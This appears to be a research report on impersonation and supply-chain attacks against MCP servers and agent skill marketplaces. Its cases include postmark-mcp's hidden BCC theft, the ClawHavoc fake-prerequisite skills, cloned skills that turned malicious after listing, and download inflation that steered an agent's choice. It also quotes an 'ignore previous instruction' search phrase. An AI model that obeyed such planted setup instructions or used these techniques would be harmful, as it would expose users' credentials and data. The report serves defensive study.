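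Exact copies of popular names will outnumber altered versions in agent tool registries that allow duplicate display names. This was the case for the names of leading GPTs, which had 7,119 exact copies and at most 5,834 altered versions, and the gap was far wider on Alexa. This prediction covers both harmless and malicious copies, and most will probably be harmless.

Researchers will also demonstrate attacks that exploit language models' naming errors before anyone documents a large criminal campaign that does so. On Alexa, the demonstrations came in 2018, and Lentzsch and colleagues still found no systematic abuse in data from 2020. The gap between demonstration and abuse could be much shorter for agents because a successful attack is worth more. A malicious Alexa skill mostly had to persuade users to say something valuable aloud. Agent skills share many of the Alexa store's weaknesses and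 can also include programs, as Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Once a user installs the wrong skill, the attacker may need nothing more from them.

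## Lookalike servers in public MCP directories

In public MCP directories, as in the Alexa store, several developers often publish tools for the same service under nearly the same name. Li and Gao surveyed these directories in late June and early July 2025 and collected 67,057 listings. They started from a list of 27 MCP registries and chose five that were large, displayed all their servers and let users submit new ones: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP and Smithery. They added npm as a sixth. For the four directories that mostly link to servers elsewhere, they crawled the index, opened each server's page and tested its link. npm has no category for MCP servers, so they collected packages that have "mcp" in their name and depend on a known MCP development kit.

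The total counts listings, so a server that appears in three directories counts three times. The four link-only directories supplied 52,539 of the listings.

### Packages that share a base name

Li and Gao looked for affix-squatting on npm by grouping packages whose names differed only by additions such as `-mcp` or `mcp-`. They found 408 groups, and in 80.6% of them the packages had different maintainers. The most common additions were `-mcp` (166 packages), `-mcp-server` (138) and the prefix `mcp-` (88).

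Most of these groups probably have innocent explanations, though they create opportunities for deception. Some base names are ordinary words, as in `mcp-image-server`, and two developers of image tools can choose the same one. Others are names of services, which independent developers' tools also have to mention. Two accounts can also belong to the same company. To show that a package is a squat, a researcher would need to know which package came first, whether the later one copied text or code or claimed a false author, and what its code does. Li and Gao didn't investigate the groups this way.

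The figure does show that users can't rely on a base name alone to find the right server. Someone who remembers "the Quillbank server" and guesses the ending could get a stranger's code. On npm, this risk applied to about 329 base names.

Li and Gao found little sign of actual attacks. They searched the tool descriptions in the four link-only directories for phrases meant to command the model, such as "ignore previous instruction", and flagged 18 servers. Most were demonstrations, including one its author had named as deliberately vulnerable. The search covered only set phrases in descriptions, so it would have missed a server that was harmful only in its code.

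### Taking over deleted and renamed GitHub accounts

The account name in a directory's GitHub link can become available to strangers in two ways.

When a developer deletes a GitHub account, its repositories disappear and the directory's links to them stop working. GitHub makes the account name available again after 90 days. An attacker can then register it and create a repository with the old name, so that the directory's link leads to the attacker's code. The directory still shows the original description.

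When a developer renames a GitHub account, the old name becomes available, but GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, so the link in the directory keeps working. If an attacker registers the old name and recreates the repository, GitHub stops redirecting, and the same link leads to the attacker's version. A user who checks only that the link works would not notice the change.

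Li and Gao took the account name from each link and asked GitHub whether such an account existed. They found 212 links to deleted accounts and 304 to renamed ones whose old names nobody held:

| Directory | Dead links | Deleted accounts open to takeover | Renamed accounts open to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 5 | 155 |
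| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 1 | 1 |

MCP Store had very few dead links but the most renamed accounts. Regularly removing dead links would fix most of the dead-link problem but would not catch any renamed accounts, because a redirected link still appears to work.

The 516 cases make up about 1% of the listings in these directories. Li and Gao didn't register any of the names, so they measured exposure rather than attacks. Some of the 212 may still have been in the 90-day waiting period, since GitHub reports an account as missing even if it was deleted recently. But a single takeover could affect everyone who follows the old link, including people who find it in a tutorial.

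Renaming an account also produces duplicates within a directory. In 139 cases, a server with the same name also appeared under the developer's new account. MCP Market, for example, had two entries for a server called Share, one pointing to the old account `amesoraqwq` and the other to its replacement, `ArcStellar2025`. Users have no obvious reason to choose the entry for the new account, which is safer.

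Li and Gao built MCPInspect, a tool that warns users before installation if the account name in a link is unclaimed. Once an attacker claims the name, the check passes because the account exists again.

### Brand names on Smithery and mcp.so

In April 2026, the security company UpGuard (2026) tried to count lookalikes by brand. It took 43 brand keywords, such as "GitHub" and "Tableau", from verified servers and searched for them among unverified servers. For every official server, it found between 3 and 15 unverified servers that matched. The matches made up 10–16% of all servers in the registries it studied, with the largest number on mcp.so.

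Under this definition, a lookalike is any unverified server that uses a brand's name. As UpGuard acknowledges, that includes both impostors and tools that honest developers built for a product such as HubSpot and named after it. It may also include companies' own servers, because verification is rare. Only 8% of the 847 Smithery servers that UpGuard sampled had an "official" badge, and UpGuard found mcp.so's criteria for such labels vague. UpGuard doesn't report checking the lookalikes for malicious code.

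The two headline figures are also hard to reconcile for mcp.so, which had over 17,000 servers. Ten percent of that is 1,700, or about 40 for each of the 43 brands. This is consistent with 15 per official server only if many brands had several official servers or UpGuard examined only part of the directory. UpGuard sells a service that monitors MCP registries for brand impersonation, so it has an interest in a broad definition. Its count is best read as the number of search results a user might have to tell apart.

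UpGuard found that Smithery listed nine remote servers for HubSpot, only one of them from HubSpot, and that all nine received traffic. The most used server for GitHub ran code from a personal account called `GigaChatTester`. GitHub's own server appeared in the same search results, so users evidently did not treat official status as decisive. Nothing suggests that the most used server was malicious, but its users depended on how well one person protected an account.

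The company also examined 18,000 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. It found many variations in the names of MCP servers, mostly in capitalization but also some misspellings. In a follow-up, UpGuard described this as evidence that developers were already installing mistyped servers. The files show that people mistype server names, but not that they installed the wrong server as a result, because the name in such a file is normally just the user's own label and doesn't determine what code runs.

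### postmark-mcp

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in public use was an exact copy of one made by Postmark, a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Postmark had its server, `postmark-mcp`, on GitHub but had never published it on npm. On 15 September 2025, an npm user called `phanpak` published Postmark's code there under the same name.

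The copy listed its author as Jabal Torres. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Torres is the Postmark employee who created the genuine server. A user who looked up the author would therefore have found a real person who worked at Postmark.

npm's name check could not have helped, because it compares a new name only with names already on npm. The genuine server was on GitHub, so `postmark-mcp` was simply available. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that users would have been safe if they had taken the server from GitHub, but many developers look for JavaScript tools on npm first.

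Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the package worked properly for 15 versions. The publisher also seemed trustworthy, with a real name, a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects and, according to The Hacker News (2025), 31 other npm packages. Then version 1.0.16 added a line to the tool that sends email. The line copied messages to an outside address using the BCC field, which other recipients can't see. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first bad version.

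Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* includes the full code, which shows why an agent would not have noticed the BCC address. After each email, the tool returned a message with the recipient, subject and identification number, but not the BCC address, so the malicious version would have looked identical to the genuine one in conversation.

The package was harmless for only about two days. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, which doesn't support Koi's account of a tool that was legitimate for months and then turned malicious. Fifteen versions can look like a long history to someone who sees only the version number. The short interval also makes it more likely that the publisher planned the theft from the start, although his motive remains unknown. He did not answer Koi's questions, and he deleted the package from npm after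 the company contacted him.

#### How many people it affected

Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and counted each as a separate organisation. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi called this a "guestimate", but news reports repeated the weekly figure as if it were a steady rate. The package was on npm for only about ten days, and The Hacker News gives its total as 1,643 downloads.

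Even that total may contain few people. As with `crossenv`, each new version attracted automated downloads, which the registry doesn't filter out, as npm's *numeric precision matters* explains. If the publisher used every version number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, there were 19 versions, and the automated share depends on how many downloads each one drew:

- At npm's 2017 estimate of 30 to 40 downloads per version, automated systems would account for 570 to 760 of the 1,643. That leaves roughly 900 to 1,100.
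- At the 100 to 150 per version that the security company Tenable measured with harmless test packages, they would account for 1,900 to 2,850, more than the actual total.

Tenable's *Download pumping* describes tests from 2026, so the rate in September 2025 may have been lower. It also describes an attacker who exploited this effect to get an npm package about 50,000 downloads in a few days by publishing more than 700 versions. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` may have released so many versions for the same reason, or just to fix mistakes.

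The number of victims could therefore be in the hundreds or close to zero, and neither Koi nor Postmark names one. The malicious line copied only messages that an agent sent through this tool, so fewer kinds of email were at risk than some descriptions suggest. For example, a company's website normally sends password resets through its own software, not through the MCP server. But an agent that emailed invoices or internal reports could have leaked every one it sent this way.

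### The fake Oura server

The next well-documented attack came from an established criminal group and used a link-only directory. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a fake version of a server that lets AI assistants read sleep and health data from an Oura Ring, a wearable device. Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, had published the genuine server on GitHub as `oura-mcp-server`, and it was not an Oura product.

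The fake was called `MCP-oura`. Someone first made a clean copy of Korbak's project under the account `YuzeHao2023`, and four other accounts copied that. About a month later, a repository with the same name but containing malware appeared under a new account, `SiddhiBagul`. It listed some of the other accounts as contributors, but not Korbak. The attackers then submitted it to MCP Market, where it appeared next to genuine servers.

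The visible source code matched the original, so a user who read it would have found nothing wrong. The malware was in the archive that users downloaded, in a heavily disguised script named `resource.txt`. The script installed itself under names similar to that of a common Windows audio driver, then fetched StealC, a program that collects saved passwords, login sessions, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Straiker attributes the attack to the group behind SmartLoader, malware that had previously spread through pirated software.

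Straiker analysed the malware in detail, and its evidence for it is strong, but its evidence for a fake community is weaker. One of the five accounts it calls fake, `punkpeye`, shares its name with a regular author on the blog of Glama, another MCP directory. The account therefore probably belongs to a real person who had copied a harmless project, as GitHub users routinely do. If Straiker misidentified this account, it may have misidentified others, and the attackers may have borrowed the credibility of real developers instead of inventing all of them. Either way, a list of contributors is weak evidence that a project is legitimate.

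Straiker says the attack exposed thousands of developers but gives no count of installations. It refers to several poisoned registries but names only MCP Market.

### Attacks later in 2026

By July 2026 the same malware had appeared on a much larger scale. Island, a security company, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a campaign it calls FakeGit. More than 800 posed as MCP servers or agent skills, with a peak in April. These had more than 600 listings in public AI registries and catalogues, but one repository can have several listings, so the number of repositories listed may be well below 600. Island also reports more than 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole campaign and does not measure how many people ran the files.

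The repositories used copied projects and developer profiles that resembled real ones. The Hacker News (2026) connects the campaign to Straiker's earlier findings and describes a newer danger that Island calls AgentBaiting, in which an AI agent searches for a tool on its own and finds one of the fakes. The attacker then doesn't need to fool a person, since copied instructions that would convince a developer may work just as well on a model.

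In a smaller case from June 2026, someone exploited a missing scope, or namespace prefix, by publishing `mcp-server-postgres` on npm, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), which lists the package as malicious. The official MCP server for the Postgres database has a scope in front of its name. The unscoped package's code ran automatically on installation and sent out data that included the computer's name. Tschacher's harmless test packages also reported basic facts about each computer, so sending such data doesn't by itself show malicious intent.

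None of these three impostor names contains a misspelling. `postmark-mcp` was an exact copy, `MCP-oura` rearranged and shortened the original, and `mcp-server-postgres` left out the scope.

### Do directories and users notice?

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether directories would accept a suspicious server in *Beyond the Protocol*. They wrote a weather tool that called a function named `get_weather_forcast`, with an "e" missing, while a correctly spelled function at the top of the file went unused. They stated in the documentation that the server simulated an attack. Smithery, mcp.so and Glama all accepted it, and Glama labelled it safe to use.

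This is good evidence that nobody at the three directories read the documentation. It is weaker evidence about their security scanners, because the misspelled function did nothing harmful and a scanner that looked only for dangerous code would have correctly found none.

The team then built a mock directory with 13 servers, four of them malicious. They recruited 20 people through university mailing lists, research institutes and recommendations from earlier participants. Most had experience in software or AI, and 18 were at least somewhat familiar with MCP. In the first task, participants chose servers for an agent that plans trips, without being warned that some were malicious.

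Participants chose 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 (75%) picked at least one malicious server. That sounds alarming, but someone who chose three of the 13 at random would also pick a malicious one about 71% of the time:

1 − (9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (13 × 12 × 11) ≈ 0.71

Compared with random choice, participants neither favored nor avoided the malicious servers. The comparison is imperfect because some servers suited the task better than others. For example, one malicious server offered weather information, which is useful for planning a trip.

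In interviews, participants said they had mainly considered what each server could do. At least 14 said star ratings, verification icons and similar signs of professionalism would make them more trusting. Nine said they stop reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few.

For the second task, the researchers told participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked them to find those four. Fourteen participants read the source code, looking for file access, outside connections and disguised code. Others considered the publisher, the description or the setup instructions. One person found all four and eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, slightly fewer than the 1.23 expected from marking four servers at random, although some participants may have marked fewer than four.

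Security experience seems to have helped. The six participants who worked in security found 2.2 malicious servers on average, compared with 0.7 for the other fourteen. But one of the six found none, and the groups are so small that a few different answers would change the comparison.

A sample of 20 people is too small for a precise estimate. Even if they had been randomly selected users, a result of 15 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 90%. They weren't randomly selected, and they knew the directory was a simulation, so they had less reason to be careful than someone installing a tool on a work computer. The study supports the modest conclusion that technically experienced people can overlook malicious servers even when they know some are present.

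The study also provides little evidence about lookalike names, because its malicious servers did not imitate known brands and participants never had to tell a genuine server from a copy. That task could be easier, because people who see two nearly identical entries may compare them, or harder, because people may be less likely to make that comparison when they recognise a name. The Oura case suggests that reading the source code, the participants' favourite method, would not have been enough either way.

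### Tools with the same name in one application

Tool names can also collide after installation. Li and Gao tested Cursor with two tools named `send_email`. Cursor adds the server's label to each tool's name to keep them apart, so the model received `mcp_email-mcp-server_send_email` and `mcp_mcp-tools_send_email`.

According to the test log, the model called the second tool by its full name, but Cursor ignored the label and ran the first `send_email` on the list. A more capable model would have got the same result, because this one had made no mistake.

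An attacker who offers a `send_email` tool could therefore receive messages meant for another server, but only if the malicious server comes first in the settings file. Many people add new servers at the end of the file, where the older tool would keep receiving the calls. An attacker could get around this by telling users in the setup instructions to paste the new entry at the top.

The collision can also happen without an attacker. Li and Gao found five servers whose descriptions include instructions for the model to call another tool by its short name. In one email server, the instruction is to finish a task and then call `mark_email_as_handled`, which removes the message from the inbox. If another server had a tool with that name, Cursor could run that tool instead.

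Of the four hosts in the study (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline), only Cursor confused tools in this way, but all four had a related weakness. If a user removed a server and later returned to an old conversation, the model could find the removed tool in the history and generate another call to it. The hosts attempted the call without checking whether the tool was still on the current list. The call failed, and the model sometimes chose an unsuitable replacement.

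Li and Gao mention no fix for the name collision in Cursor. Their tests date from 2025, so current versions may behave differently. To fix the collision, a host only has to match the full name, which the model already returns. Until a host does that, users can protect themselves by disabling servers they aren't using.

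## Fake and cloned skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps. People often connect OpenClaw to their email, calendar and files. Attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub within weeks of its launch in January 2026, whereas malicious MCP servers had at first been discovered one at a time.

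Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's emergency response team. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found no evidence that ClawHub scanned skills for malware. Users had trouble keeping track of official names because the developers renamed the agent from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw in quick succession. According to an appendix to *ClawHavoc* that is labelled as AI-generated, fraudsters took the project's old GitHub and X account names within ten seconds of their release.

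### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, and a few accounts added more over the next two days. Mass publication began on 31 January. Antiy CERT counted 386 malicious skills from seven accounts in that wave, 354 of them from an account called `hightower6eu`.

On 1 February, Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The researcher Oren Yomtov carried it out with his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, 12% of the marketplace. Koi attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

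Most of these skills contained no malware themselves but tricked users into installing it. The attackers wrote long, professional-looking instructions with a "Prerequisites" section, which told the user to install a helper program before using the skill. It told Windows users to download a locked archive that antivirus software couldn't scan, and Mac users to paste a command into the terminal. The supposed helper then stole passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

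*MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills (86.3%) from public ClawHub repositories. The paper acknowledges that this figure mostly reflects a few large campaigns. In such attacks, the name only has to get the skill chosen, because the instructions carry out the rest of the attack.

### Why the counts range from 341 to 1,184

Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious skills, more than three times Koi's total, only four days later. Its count covers every malicious package in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including those already removed, while Koi counted the skills available when it ran its audit.

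Koi didn't break its total down by publisher, but OpenSourceMalware did in a count it last updated on 3 February:

| Publisher | OpenSourceMalware | Antiy CERT |
|---|---|---|
| `hightower6eu` | 354 | 677 |
| `sakaen736jih` | Not listed | 390 |
| `moonshine-100rze` | Not listed | 60 |
| `zaycv` | 8 | 19 |
| `jordanprater` | 16 | 10 |
| `aslaep123` | 4 | 14 |
| Others | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 386 | 1,184 |

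The first three accounts published 773 of the 798 extra packages. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-checking service, counted 314 malicious skills from `hightower6eu` on 2 February, when the account was still publishing. Antiy CERT may also have counted several versions of one skill as separate packages. Neither list is complete, since OpenSourceMalware found more skills from `jordanprater` than Antiy CERT did.

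Koi raised its own count of malicious skills to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. That count had more than doubled, but malicious skills' share of the marketplace had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

Two studies found fewer malicious skills. *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 ClawHub skills and judged 49 likely to be malicious. The skills it names include several from late January, so its sample may predate the mass uploads. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 agent skills and attributed 54.1% of the malicious activity to one actor who used a template to impersonate brands.

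As on npm and PyPI, a few prolific publishers dominate the larger totals. Two accounts were responsible for 90% of Antiy CERT's 1,184 packages.

### What the names imitated

Koi published the slug of every malicious skill it found. Its ClawHavoc list contains 336 names, one more than the total in its text. They can be sorted by what each name refers to:

| Reference | Names | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
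| ClawHub itself | 28 | 8% | `cllawhub` |
| Another company, service or product | 182 | 54% | `google-workspace-2z5dp` |
| A cryptocurrency or its network | 49 | 15% | `solana-07bcb` |
| A function only | 76 | 23% | `wallet-tracker-0ghsk` |
| Unclear | 1 | Under 1% | `amir` |

Only the first group clearly imitates specific software, the command-line tool for installing skills from ClawHub. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill called `clawhub` that posed as this tool. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but a variant named `clawdhub1` was still available and had nearly 100 installations.

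Koi calls the whole group typosquats, but few of the names are misspellings. One is exactly `clawhub`, four have an extra character (`clawhub1`, `clawhubb`, `clawwhub` and `cllawhub`), and `clawhubcli` adds an abbreviation. The other 22 add a hyphen and five random characters, as in `clawhub-6yr3b`. Outside this group, `polymarkets` adds a letter to the name of the prediction market Polymarket.

The second group is harder to classify because, as with MCP servers, honest developers also name skills after the services they work with. Of the 336 skills, 210 (just over 60%) imitated someone if such names count as imitation, and 28 did if they don't. The remaining names presented the skills as useful new tools, such as a program for finding lost bitcoins.

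Koi didn't compare the malicious skills with legitimate ones of the same name, so the list can't show how many copied a particular skill. Some base names came from other malicious skills. For example, `jordanprater` published malware as `youtube-summarize`, `youtube-video-downloader` and `youtube-thumbnail-grabber`, and `hightower6eu` published dozens of copies under these names with random endings added.

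Of the 336 names, 323 (96%) consist of one of 15 base names and a random ending, as in `youtube-summarize-11y0i`. No one would type such a name by accident. The ending gave each copy its own slug, so one account could fill the search results for "youtube" with near-identical skills. Each of these names is six edits from its base name, so a check for close misspellings would have missed nearly the entire campaign. Limiting how many similar skills one account could publish would have been much more effective.

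The skills that imitated ClawHub were downloaded most. OpenSourceMalware found more than 3,000 downloads across about 30 variants of `clawhub`, or roughly 100 each. About 26 variants of `yahoo-finance` averaged around 40, and about 60 YouTube skills averaged 7. Automated systems may have made many of these downloads, but they would probably fetch all the copies at similar rates. The higher average for `clawhub` therefore suggests that people were looking for ClawHub's tool by name, although one popular copy could explain much of the difference.

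`hightower6eu` had almost 7,000 downloads in all, or about 20 per skill. None of these reports counts infected computers.

### Malicious skills that passed the scanners

ClawHub began scanning skills for malware in February. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for malicious skills that users could still download between February and May. Its June 2026 report describes five such skills.

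Two skills posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They appeared on 17 May with the same kind of fake prerequisite as in ClawHavoc, but a different server and different malware. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and had no verdict on the other.

A third skill, `omnicogg`, delivered Atomic macOS Stealer and escaped detection by exceeding the limits on what scanners would process. The security company JFrog exposed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

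The other two skills made money from the agent's behaviour. `money-radar` offered advice on banks and brokers, and directed the agent to recommend links that earned its publisher a commission. The agent fetched the list of links from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations at will. `letssendit` had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price.

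Only the TradingView skills used another company's name. The five examples show that an attacker can succeed with a truthful-looking description and no borrowed name, but they are too few to show which method is most common. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious later

In the summer of 2026, an attacker used copied skills to gain many installations before adding malware. This happened on skills.sh, a directory run by the web hosting company Vercel, not on ClawHub. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from code changes and archived pages.

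The target was Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose developers publish skills for it under the GitHub organisation `paperclipai`. On 2 July the attacker created an organisation called `getpaperclipai` and copied the entire project there. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and access keys. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day. They remained online until Zenity reported them and Vercel removed them on 2 August.

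The skills kept their original names, although Zenity calls them typosquats. The owner's name was misleading because it put a plausible word in front of the real one. The attacker did misspell the campaign's web address, `getpaperclipp.com`, with an extra "p".

skills.sh made the later change easy because it doesn't keep its own copies of skills. According to *Context Matters* (2026), it requires no login from publishers and downloads each skill directly from GitHub. The attacker only had to edit the GitHub repository, and the existing listing then delivered the new version. The same paper found 77 skills on skills.sh that relied on five repositories open to takeover, because their owners had renamed their GitHub accounts.

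#### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip copies. Zenity points out that this total counts installs rather than users, across several skills, so it isn't the number of victims.

In the archived figures for 11 July, six skills had 46,600 installs in total, and the leading one had 7,800. Six times 7,800 is 46,800, so all six had almost the same number. Most users probably installed the whole set at once and were counted six times in the total. Zenity reports nearly 300,000 installs for individual skills at the end, which also fits a total of 1.7 million for six skills.

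The set was therefore probably installed fewer than 300,000 times. Even fewer people would have installed it, because some installations were repeated or automated. Many installations may also have done no harm, because the main skill files directed the agent to the malicious setup guide only when Paperclip needed to be installed or started. The number of people who lost credentials is unknown.

The same attacker had much less success on PyPI. On 13 July, security researchers spotted the fake package `browser-use-headless`, which imitated the tool Browser Use, in under two hours. A week later, they caught `paperclip-ai` within an hour. The malicious skills on ClawHub lasted 22 days. More people monitor new PyPI packages for malware, and the skills also had the advantage of starting out as clean copies.

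Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers had reserved for later use, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

#### "Improved" copies

In another campaign, starting in July 2026, an attacker published supposedly better versions of popular coding skills under names with added words, such as `ponytail-improved` for `ponytail`. The fake skills installed a Windows program that steals passwords. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR found 487 GitHub repositories still carrying the malware on 26 November.

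Of the 487 repositories, 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users make of an existing repository, so they weren't all separate attacks. Another 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered using a stolen access token. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed all three security audits.

### Reaching the top of the rankings

An attacker can also make a new skill look established without copying another skill's name. In March 2026, researchers at the security company Silverfort found a flaw that let anyone raise a ClawHub skill's download count without downloading it. ClawHub limited repeated downloads from the same user or address, but an unprotected function bypassed those limits.

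Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then requested more than 20,000 false downloads of it. Within minutes it was the top skill in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Each time, it sent the researchers only the user's name and network domain. One active user could account for many of these runs.

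The researchers also asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose their skill, citing its high search score. This was a single demonstration, but it shows that a false download count can influence an agent much as it influences a person.

Someone who searches for an Outlook skill without knowing who makes the best one will probably treat the top result as the standard choice, so a high position partly substitutes for a trusted name. An attacker who exploits this is using a false reputation to get the skill installed, though it isn't strictly impersonation because the skill doesn't claim to come from another publisher.

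ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report. Downloads had little weight in the search formula that Saha and colleagues later reconstructed, so ClawHub may also have changed how it ranks skills. Preventing fake downloads would not stop publishers from advertising their skills, or from changing a skill after it has become popular honestly.

### What scanners catch

ClawHub now uses three kinds of scanner, and Koc and colleagues compared their results for 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. An OpenAI model reviewed the scanners' evidence, along with each skill's origin and history, and gave a final verdict, classing 206 skills as malicious.

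| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and links, for known malware | 5,225 | 73% |
| Static analysis | Code and text, for risky patterns | 4,434 | 13% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and permissions, for risky behaviour | 32,856 | 7% |

The three scanners flagged 35,600 skills between them, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the full set of skills.

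Most of the disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of the skills on ClawHub. Its developers at NVIDIA designed it to point out risks, including ones that a user may reasonably accept. For example, a skill that syncs private meeting notes deserves a warning even if it isn't malicious. But the other two scanners, VirusTotal and static analysis, also rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586, or 6.5%.

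The scanners look for different things, so disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. The final verdicts aren't a reliable standard for judging the scanners either, because a language model produced them and no person checked them for this study. Several authors work for OpenClaw's foundation or NVIDIA, but the results are hardly favorable to their products.

For 50 of the 206 malicious skills (24%), no scanner raised an alarm. The model classified these as malicious based on other information, such as who had published them. Such information matters for detecting impersonation because a clean copy of someone else's skill contains nothing for a malware scanner to find.

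#### A harmless skill that changed after review

In June 2026, AIR tested whether a skill could pass a scan and become dangerous later. The company created `brand-landingpage`, a skill for building web pages with Google's design tool Stitch (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill directed agents to setup instructions at `stitch-design.ai`, which looked like Stitch's address but was controlled by AIR.

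AIR first pointed the link to Google's real documentation, and every scanner it tried marked the skill as safe. AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days, and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions to run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but it could have done anything the agent could do.

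AIR, which was about to launch its own marketplace of vetted skills, says it reached about 26,000 agents, but no one has confirmed that figure. The method is better supported. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub. The security firm Trail of Bits had also got test skills past ClawHub's malware detector and several other scanners three weeks earlier.

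The misleading name was in the link, not in the skill's slug, so a name check in the registry would have found no problem. Rescanning the skill would not have helped either, because its own files never changed. A scanner would have to open the linked page, detect that it didn't belong to Google and keep checking it for changes. It would be simpler to require publishers to include all setup instructions in the skill, so that any change produces a new version for the registry to review.

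### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub was slow to respond at first. When OpenSourceMalware updated its report on 3 February, most of the malicious skills were still in ClawHub's GitHub repository, despite several attempts to contact the project. ClawHub removed most of them over the next few days. On 5 February, Antiy CERT could still reach 60 packages from one account, which had been downloaded a total of 14,285 times.

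OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, let users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three people had reported. The system was quick to introduce, but it relied on users recognising malware, and three false reports could hide a legitimate skill.

Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every published skill. A language model also reads the skill's instructions and code. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans active skills daily. OpenClaw said at the time that the system was "not a silver bullet" and might miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. In June, OpenClaw added NVIDIA's scanner.

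OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* now prohibits filling the marketplace's search results with near-identical skills, inflating download counts, republishing other people's skills without permission and making false claims of affiliation. The first rule covers most of what `hightower6eu` did. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users can report impersonation, while disputes over who owns a namespace go through a separate process.

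These measures make another campaign like ClawHavoc less likely to succeed, since hundreds of copies from one account are easy to detect automatically. It's harder to tell how much safer ClawHub has become overall. Koi found that 12% of skills were malicious in February, and the verdicts in Koc and colleagues' data put the share at 0.3% in May, but the two used different methods. The marketplace also grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), and that growth alone could have greatly reduced the share of malicious skills.

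## Names that language models get wrong

In the ClawHub attacks, a malicious skill had to attract someone browsing a list. An attacker can also find out which wrong names language models tend to produce and register them first. Alexa's predictable speech-recognition errors gave attackers a similar opportunity, but an agent can put the wrong name directly into an install command.

### Invented package names

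Researchers first studied this problem in computer code. Programs written by language models usually rely on packages, and some of the packages the models name don't exist. Seth Larson, who works on Python's security, coined the term "slopsquatting" for registering such a name and publishing malware under it.

The best-known measurement is *We Have a Package for You!*, which Joseph Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether each recommended package existed. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports that 19.7% did not. The models invented 205,474 different names. About half were not variants of real names, so a registry's similarity check would find no match for them. Churchill adds that a model tends to invent the same names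 when it gets similar requests, so an attacker can predict which names to register.

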